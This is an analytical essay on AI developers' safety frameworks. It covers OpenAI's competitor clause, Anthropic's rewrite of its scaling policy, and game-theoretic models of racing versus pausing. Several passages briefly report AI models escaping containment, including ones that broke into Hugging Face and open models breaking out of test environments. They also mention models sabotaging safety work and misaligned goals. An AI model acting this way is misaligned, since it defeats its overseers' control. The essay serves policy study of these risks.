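The test also gets easier to pass as more developers pass it. By the time a tenth developer applies it, the previous nine have raised the baseline to 1.45%, so the tenth developer's own 0.05 points are an increase of about 3.4%, compared with 5% for A. OpenAI's condition does not address this, because it concerns only the effect of OpenAI's own adjustment. A developer could fix the problem by asking what would happen if every company in its position made the same choice, or by always measuring from the baseline before anyone loosened their safeguards.

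Suppose finally that B repairs its model in December and its 1% risk falls to almost nothing. The ten other developers still have weak filters, and their models carry a combined risk of 0.5%, compared with at most 0.1% under their original limits. The reason for loosening has gone, but each company's safeguards stay loose until it chooses to tighten them, at some cost to its business.

### When the marginal argument is sound

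In the example, all of A's 0.05 points are new risk. Often some of that risk would exist anyway, because a person who wants to misuse a model needs only one. If A's model would carry a 0.05% risk as the only one available, but four out of five people who might misuse it would otherwise use B's, it adds only 0.01 points, which is within A's limit. If B's model were just as capable and just as easy to get, A's might add almost nothing. Strong filters on A's model would then protect almost nobody, and they would still block some students and doctors with innocent questions.

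This is the best argument for competitor clauses, and a good one, but it assumes that attackers can easily switch between models. A clever but poorly funded attacker may not know which model has the weakest filters, and a second unguarded model gives every attacker another chance to succeed.

The argument fails when the danger comes from the model itself. If B's model might escape its developer's control, A's model is no less likely to escape, so the two risks add up. A rival's carelessness could not have justified OpenAI loosening its containment of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

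OpenAI's framework already distinguishes between malicious users and misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and lists different safeguards for each. Its competitor clause does not make this distinction and applies to the level of safeguards across a field. In hacking, that includes the measures that stop a model from attacking OpenAI. OpenAI could restrict the clause to safeguards against misuse and keep the sound part of the argument.

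This reasoning applies even less well to self-improvement, the third field OpenAI tracks. OpenAI worries that AI research could speed up until the company can no longer spot new dangers in time. If a rival loses track of its own models, that doesn't help OpenAI keep track of OpenAI's. OpenAI might still fear falling behind such a rival, but that is a separate argument about whether it is dangerous for careful companies to lose the lead.

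### Criticism and OpenAI's defence

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone" and said that competitive pressure really drove its decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, but he was objecting to a different change, which ended the requirement for safety tests of fine-tuned models. He was glad overall to see the framework updated.

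OpenAI had anticipated the charge. It said it was promising to stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." In a strict race to the bottom, each company undercuts the last, and OpenAI's condition should prevent that among companies that honour it. If company B has no filters and company A keeps weak ones, a third company can't cite A to justify having none. But every company can cite B, so they may all end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than the most reckless developer's and much weaker than those they started with. Tegmark's phrase exaggerates how far safeguards could fall under the clause, but he is right that they could fall.

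The clause may also discourage recklessness. A developer that releases a dangerous model early hopes to win customers while its more careful rivals hold back, and it has less to gain if those rivals may follow. The public acknowledgement would also amount to an accusation that another developer had behaved irresponsibly, which is awkward for both companies. The blogger who wanted a third party to compare safeguards made this point too, and suggested that OpenAI should have to name the other developer and explain what that developer had done wrong. Naming the developer would make the effect much stronger. The effect would be weak against a developer that gives its model away and has no customers to lose.

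Another defence is that companies can always rewrite their policies, so a clause that sets conditions for loosening safeguards is better than no clause. OpenAI's clause commits it in advance to giving an explanation. Anthropic's experience weakens this defence somewhat, because it dropped its promise to pause by amending its policy and never used the exception.

### Has a developer ever used a competitor clause?

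No developer has announced that it lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly and has not done so, which is decent evidence that it has not used its clause. The lack of announcements is much weaker evidence that rivals' conduct has had no effect, because OpenAI can take baseline risk into account without announcing it, and Google DeepMind and Meta have not promised to announce changes.

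OpenAI moved toward stricter safeguards when it first had to deal with a model at the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking and needed stronger safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), every earlier OpenAI model had been at High or below. A company is more likely to need the clause when it is behind its rivals, and OpenAI was apparently ahead of most of them in this field, so it had little reason to cite a rival's recklessness.

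That could change fairly soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". Constantin noted that open models had also already broken out of their test environments. An open-weight model with Critical hacking ability would be the clearest trigger for the clause, because OpenAI could test it directly and nobody could recall it.

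OpenAI may have changed the clause by then. In May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching levels it had only imagined in 2023. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI promised to combine its safeguards for training and release in the new version, but did not mention the competitor clause.

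The Frontier Governance Framework contains no competitor clause. If OpenAI relaxed its Preparedness Framework because of a rival, its promise to regulators not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels would still stand. OpenAI decides what is acceptable under this framework too, but it must document its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

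## What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It replaced the promise to pause with a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, and three commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic's main reason was that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

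### The plan and the recommendations

The new policy lists four dangerous abilities and gives two responses to each, one for Anthropic and one for every developer.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as those it switched on in May 2025 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
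| Replace the rare experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same case for well-funded teams |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models, in ways that make a catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | Make a strong case that its systems will not do this |
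| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' goals and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong case that nobody, including leading states and its own chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows, though it gives no guarantee. It makes no such forecast for the second and fourth rows, where the attackers could include hostile states. RAND, a research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights, and Anthropic thinks its recommendations in those two rows would probably require about level four. RAND considers level five "currently not possible", as Anthropic pointed out when it announced the rewrite.

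The second row illustrates what Anthropic gave up. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Under the old policy, a model that reached the threshold would have needed stronger safeguards than any Anthropic then had. For models with a similar ability, Anthropic now plans protections "at least as strong" as the existing ones, covering more kinds of use. Those protections may be enough, but the company could carry out this plan by applying its present filters to more subjects.

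In May 2026, with version 3.3, Anthropic redefined the ability in this row. The February text covered models that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new text requires the model to replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapon only has to be about as damaging as COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so it's hard to tell whether a model will now reach it sooner or later.

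### Public goals and Risk Reports

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic may change the goals, but it has promised to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to reach it. The roadmap is meant to pressure the company into doing safety work that would otherwise lose out to more commercial projects.

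One goal from February was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people who find such flaws. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters since April. This is progress, and outsiders could see the goal and the deadline in advance. But Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and graded the result, and missing the goal would not have obliged it to stop anything.

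The Roadmap has since come closer to addressing a pause. In the October edition, Anthropic promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it has crossed any of the four thresholds and whether its protections match the industry recommendations, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It then lists the argument's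 limitations and includes a review of the argument by Claude.

Risk Reports change how Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop if it could not provide the required safeguards or an equivalent. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh benefits against risks and publish their reasoning. Anthropic could report that a model fell short of the industry recommendations and release it anyway without breaching its policy. But its staff have less reason to play down a risk, because admitting one no longer forces Anthropic to stop.

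Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic used to share the complete text with all staff who have ordinary clearance, but since version 3.4 it has to share it with only 200 employees.

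Reviewers may also be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk.

### Three commitments about competitors

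Anthropic's firm promises to delay are now all in Appendix A, a short table headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". The company calls them "necessarily high-level and limited" and warns that it often won't have enough information to know whether they apply.

The first commitment applies when Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has developed a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. "Highly capable" means, roughly, able to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and will delay development and deployment until it can make that argument. But it may end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

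Anthropic needs clear evidence about what its rivals will not do before it starts this delay, and that evidence is hard to get when companies keep unreleased models secret. Its leaders can end the delay just by changing their minds about the lead. Doubt about rivals therefore makes a delay less likely to begin and more likely to end.

The second commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and will delay until it can. One careless competitor would release Anthropic from this commitment, and so would one that publishes too little for anyone to judge. If there were four competitors with highly capable models, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing convincing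 evidence, the chance that all four would do so is about 41%.

Competitor clauses like OpenAI's set a strict requirement that the developer can relax if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic now has no default requirement to delay and accepts one only if all its rivals behave well or none of them is close.

The third commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces the main risks significantly more than its own, and that it could adopt the safeguard with about the same effort as the competitor or less. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. This is the easiest commitment to trigger, because one competitor with a better safeguard is enough and the commitment isn't limited to highly capable models.

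None of these commitments requires a delay in what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Suppose Company A, from the earlier example, had adopted Appendix A. Its model helps novices make a biological weapon, but "highly capable" currently refers only to AI research, so neither commitment to delay applies. The company would still plan to keep its filters as strong as before. If it fell short, it would have to report this but would not have to stop.

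Suppose instead that A's model doubles the pace of AI research in March, and that B's will do the same in June. If A's leaders regard three months as "soon", the first commitment doesn't apply. Nobody knows what safeguards B will use, so the second doesn't apply either, and A can keep training. If B were two years behind, A would have to delay until either it had a strong argument for safety or B had nearly caught up.

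### The meaning of "highly capable"

In February, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. After readers found this unclear, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that the definition refers to twice as much progress, not twice as much work from each researcher. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, in which case progress would not double.

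Since April, there have been two ways to reach the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with the automation of research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

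Anthropic uses effective compute to illustrate a doubling in the pace of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the pace has doubled when effective compute grows 81-fold, not 18-fold, in one year.

Version 3.4 made this second route harder. Suppose effective compute has grown ninefold a year for several years and still does, but Anthropic estimates that growth would have slowed to threefold by now without AI's help. Two years of threefold growth also make ninefold, so the rate has doubled by version 3.1's definition. Since July, Anthropic has also had to compare the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. That pace is ninefold a year in this example, so growth would have to reach 81-fold a year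 to count as doubled.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development more and more, and that steady progress may not accelerate. This is reasonable given the threshold's purpose, but the stricter test may also mean that the commitments to delay and the compulsory outside review take effect later.

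Small differences can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold like this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that METR had calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

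On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

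Acting on a forecast gives Anthropic time to prepare, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. The prospectus does not name or date the future models. If one of them is imminent, Anthropic has met half of the condition for the first commitment in Appendix A. The other half is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which is hard to imagine while Anthropic is racing OpenAI. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

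### Pausing in other cases

The February version of Appendix A did not mention pausing outside its three scenarios. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit.

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The delay was for six weeks, and the company could extend it in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

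*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's new measures as voluntary and unilateral. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise has no exception for competition, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and Amodei gave no test that would show outsiders when the leaders ought to believe it.

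Amodei also announced a waiting period, which Anthropic calls an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström had already compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure. Two weeks is short, but the wait does not depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic's staff could easily tell whether the company had kept to it, which is not true of the commitments to delay in Appendix A.

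### Who approves marginal-risk reasoning?

Under version 3, Anthropic can still justify a model by its marginal risk, but it has to disclose more when it does so. If it judges that the industry's systems together pose a high absolute risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its Risk Report must cover four further subjects:

- how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors
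- how much the comparison affected its decision
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

If marginal-risk reasoning plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is an improvement, because in ordinary cases, as under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and only inform the two bodies. The rule is also stricter than OpenAI's clause, which leaves the decision to the company's leadership.

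The rule has some gaps. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role was major, and the executives who want to proceed also approve the ordinary reports. Approval applies to the report, not the release, and reports can be six months apart. The policy doesn't clearly prevent Anthropic from releasing a model between reports and seeking approval later.

Anthropic also defines marginal-risk analysis narrowly, as an argument that its own systems' risks look relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If its executives argued instead that releasing a risky model would fund valuable safety research, that would be an argument about benefits, and the two executives could probably approve it themselves, even though it may rest on the same fear of falling behind. The rule would be harder to avoid if the board and the Trust had to approve any report that found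 a high absolute risk, whatever the justification.

### Was the old promise binding?

The rewrite caused a dispute over whether Anthropic had broken its word. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, listed version 3 among nine complaints about the company, saying it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot show that risks are under control. Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz (2026) published the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, but defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had been expensive for the company, such as its strong safeguards against biological weapons.

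People who thought the promise was binding had good reasons. When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy in 2024, it said in its summary of the changes that it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Critics can also quote Anthropic staff such as Hubinger, who called such policies "pauses done right".

Some outsiders never believed the promise. Well before the rewrite, one critic wrote that the policy did not strictly require a pause, that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and that the policy's presentation had misled people in AI safety.

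Karnofsky partly agrees with the critics. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued, correctly, that Anthropic could always revise the policy. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky wrote that his hopes for such policies had not relied on ironclad commitments. He thought any safeguard that companies widely practised or publicly supported could influence later laws.

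On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that it was finding a crossing "increasingly difficult" to rule out. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold. Despite the timing, the company doesn't seem to have done this to escape an imminent pause, although it did escape later ones. One of the old requirements at the threshold was a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had already started to publish such reports without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, and version 3.0 made them a regular duty.

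Anthropic defends the change by saying it was open about a promise it might not be able to keep. It had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and it noted that it could have defined them so that compliance was easy. It decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and instead changed the policy before reaching those levels. This was more honest than keeping a strict-sounding promise and defining it so that it required little. Anthropic had also kept its promise at the one threshold where it had to act, by switching on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

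But the company may have benefited from the promise for two and a half years. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, it helped Anthropic compete for staff, and Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it required a sacrifice. Withdrawing the promise openly is better than quietly breaking it, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the next promise that would be hard to keep.

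Williams and Freund, in their assessment for GovAI, first reacted negatively to version 3 but later became more positive. They count the end of the commitment to pause as a real change, but note that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. They add that the new system still relies largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

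## Does stopping alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone can leave everyone less safe. This may be right in some circumstances, but it depends on how much risk the developer removes by stopping and how much more dangerous other developers become as a result. Supporters of the argument seldom estimate either amount.

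### The argument, premise by premise

In the introduction to its current policy, Anthropic argues that one developer stopping alone could make the world less safe, because catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would fall behind and could no longer contribute much to safety research or the public good. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company added that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation that is needed.

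How much a company reduces total risk by stopping depends on how the developers' risks combine. If each company's model could be stolen or escape independently of the others, the risks roughly add up, and a company that stops removes its own share. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead use a mathematical model of two competing firms in which the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what current safety knowledge can handle. The firm that is behind adds no danger, so it removes none by stopping. If the leader stops, the danger shrinks as safety knowledge improves, unless the other firm overtakes it. Real risks are probably a mixture of both kinds.

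The claim that rivals will not stop describes the industry fairly well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among American developers that progress might soon demand a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. This doesn't show that stopping alone makes the world less safe, though. If rivals carry on as before, a company that stops removes its own risk and adds none. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it makes rivals more dangerous.

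Stopping alone could make the world less safe if careless developers inherit the lead, which is most plausible when they are close behind. Critics of this argument answer that a leader's stop also slows its followers, because they learn from its work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it draws about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's advances, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the four-fifths from them, so the figures are not evidence that real followers copy this much. In the model, the follower catches up sooner when the two sides are more alike, taking 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

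How much influence and safety research a developer loses depends on what it stops. A developer that halts training can keep selling and studying its existing models. Its revenue, staff and standing with governments would decline mainly as those models fell behind competitors' models. This part of the argument is therefore much stronger against a stop of several years than against one of several months.

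### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that Company A, the careful developer, adds 2 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and Company B, the careless one, adds 6. The total is about 8 points. If A stops, its 2 points disappear, but three other things may change:

- B may win A's customers and staff and grow faster, which adds x points.
- A may do less safety research, some of which would have made B's models safer, which adds y points.
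- B or governments may respond by slowing down, which removes z points.

The new total is 6 + x + y − z. It is lower than 8 only if x + y − z is less than 2.

| What happens after A stops | x | y | z | Total risk (8 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B carries on exactly as before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B gains some business and A's safety research shrinks | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| B gains a lot of business and A's safety research ends | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
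| The same, but governments respond by slowing B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

A rough rule for x follows from the same figures. Suppose that A and B are the same size and that each company's risk grows in proportion to its business. If all of A's business moved to B, B's risk would double, adding 6 points. If a third of it moved, B's risk would rise by 2 points, cancelling the 2 points A had removed. So, leaving y and z aside, A's stop helps as long as less than a third of its business moves to B. That threshold is A's risk divided by B's, or 2/6.

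This rule favours continuing if A is very careful. If A added half a point of risk instead of 2, stopping would do harm whenever more than a twelfth of its business moved to B. But a halt clause applies when a company's safeguards have fallen behind its model, and by then the company is adding more than 2 points. If A's new model would add 6, the same as B's, stopping helps even if nearly all of A's business moves. A developer that cites its carefulness as a reason not to stop needs to show that it is still careful with the model in question.

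The assumption that risk grows with business fits misuse better than loss of control. The risk that B loses control of a model in training depends more on its chips and researchers than on its number of customers, and B needs time to turn new revenue into more chips and researchers. So for loss of control, x probably starts small and grows the longer A stays stopped.

### Evidence on the three quantities

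I know of no direct measurement of x, y or z. The closest substitute is a set of mathematical models published in 2026, and most of their numbers are assumptions.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to addressing this question. In Gan's model, three labs race through the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends half its computing power on making its AI more capable. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, both figures again from the AI Futures Project's scenario. If one lab cuts this research almost to nothing, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three labs cut it almost to nothing, the chance falls to 6%.

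The lone stop thus reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own restraint. Gan assumes that each lab causes a third of the danger, so the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had ignored the stop. The other labs' slowing down (z) accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

The rivals slow because each now has a better chance of becoming the commercial leader, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain by hurrying. But when the restraint is small, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize for leading is more than three times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or not. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. The baseline assumes a ratio of exactly three, but nobody knows the real ratio, so a modest slowdown by one lab could encourage either restraint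 or racing.

In Gan's model, labs cannot take one another's customers, chips or staff, and their safety research does not make rivals safer. The model therefore leaves out these two effects, which are the ones that worry Anthropic. The result is good evidence that a lone stop is a weak substitute for a joint one, but it provides little evidence about whether a lone stop does harm.

In Gan's two-country model, how much a halt helps depends on whether the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If it does, a 12-month halt by the leader alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, nearly as far as the 27% that a joint halt of the same length achieves. If each country's programme instead runs to its end, even a two-year joint halt leaves the risk at 79%.

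The same model also supports Anthropic's worry. When the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk makes the leader's programme safer but raises the risk to the world. The ceiling slows the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up at that point. A triggered halt has the same drawback because it begins only after a dangerous ability has appeared.

A stop could at first increase safety research, because the company would have spare chips and researchers. Anthropic's worry makes more sense later, when the company has less money and is studying models that rivals have surpassed. If Amodei is right that researchers can learn far more about safety from today's models than from those of 2023, a developer stuck with old models would eventually have less to contribute. But rivals, universities and government institutes also do safety research, so y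 is only the loss of A's contribution to the field.

Whether stopping alone makes the world less safe depends heavily on what persuades governments. Williams and Freund accept that companies face a collective action problem, in which each acting sensibly on its own can leave them all worse off. But they argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They think a Risk Report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies a release will not have the same effect. This is convincing, because a company gives up far more by stopping than by publishing a warning.

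A costly signal can still fail if the audience misreads it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic who wants it to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic should not stop merely because its old policy required it, since outsiders would conclude that the company had sabotaged itself with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. On this view, z would be larger if the company could show alarming evidence when it stopped. That would be difficult in Karnofsky's "grey zone", where a company can neither rule out a danger nor prove it.

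Past imitation is weak evidence for z. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on those frameworks. So rivals and governments do copy Anthropic, but writing a framework takes little effort and may win customers. The essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects that the usual argument ignores many possible effects of a lone pause. That is fair, but including those effects could favour either side.

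### Responsibility and example

Some people object to the argument on the grounds that a developer is responsible for the risk its own model imposes, regardless of the total risk or what others do. thezvi thinks there is a reasonably strong case that a company of good character would not impose a material risk of extinction on the planet.

The reply is that A's good character does little for the people harmed. If A's stop raised the total from 8 points to 9, A would have avoided doing harm itself but left everyone less safe. This reply would be decisive if A knew the totals. But while A can be fairly sure of removing its own 2 points, x, y and z depend on guesses about other people's decisions, and A has a financial reason to guess that x is high. So I think the objection works best as a rule about the burden of proof. A company that wants to continue with a dangerous model should have to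 publish its estimates of these effects and let someone with no stake in the answer check them.

Another objection is that if A drops a promise because of competition, its rivals learn that they can free A from its promises by racing. thezvi expected Anthropic's rewrite to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices, and warned that "endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences". Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

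Defenders of Anthropic's rewrite reply that hope for cooperation had already faded. thezvi quotes the researcher davidad, who thought that voluntary slowdowns could plausibly have led to an international agreement in 2024 but no longer can, and that racing now gives most living people their best chance. Later events don't settle the question. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning six months after the rewrite, so the rewrite did not end all restraint in the industry, but the pause lasted only two weeks.

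If a company promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do, they can take the lead without expecting a response. It could instead promise to pause only while they do, which would let it threaten to start again. Whether such a threat helps depends on what kind of race the companies are in.

### Two kinds of race

Game theorists call an outcome stable if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. A race can be stable for two different reasons.

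In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Trust" world, in which each side would rather stop if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it is afraid of stopping alone.

In Gan's two-country model, survival is worth 1 to each side and strategic control of the future is worth 4. If both sides do the same thing, they share control equally, and if only one races, it takes all of it. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff and stopping subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which destroys everything of value, is 10% if both stop, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. If both stop, each side gets 90% of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A side that races alone gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2. The middle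 column below gives all four results. The last column assumes instead that one racer is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two.

| What the two sides do | Your result if a lone racer brings a 20% risk | Your result if a lone racer brings a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| You race and the other stops | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| You stop and the other races | 0.6 | 0.4 |

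At a 20% risk, racing is better for you whether the other side stops (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). Both sides therefore race and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 by both stopping. At 40%, stopping is better if the other side stops (2.5 against 2.2). Above a risk of 34%, mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by racing alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because stopping while the other side races is still the worst result. With these numbers, stopping is the better choice only if you think the other side is more than two-thirds likely to stop.

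Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about states deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence. When states consider a catastrophe worse than losing the race, a Trust world becomes possible. When they fear a rival's victory more, the race is the only stable outcome, especially if they are nearly level. The researchers also describe a world where catastrophe looks bad enough that each side stops whatever the other does, and one where the leader is confident enough to pause but the laggard sees its chance and races. The last is roughly the situation Anthropic fears.

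*Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of such a race. According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, competitors in the model skimp on safety in order to win, and they skimp more when they know a lot about each other's progress. The model does not produce a Trust world, because it does not let a catastrophe be worse than a rival's victory. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is bleaker. It measures each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with nothing subtracted for catastrophe, so anyone who pauses alone loses by assumption.

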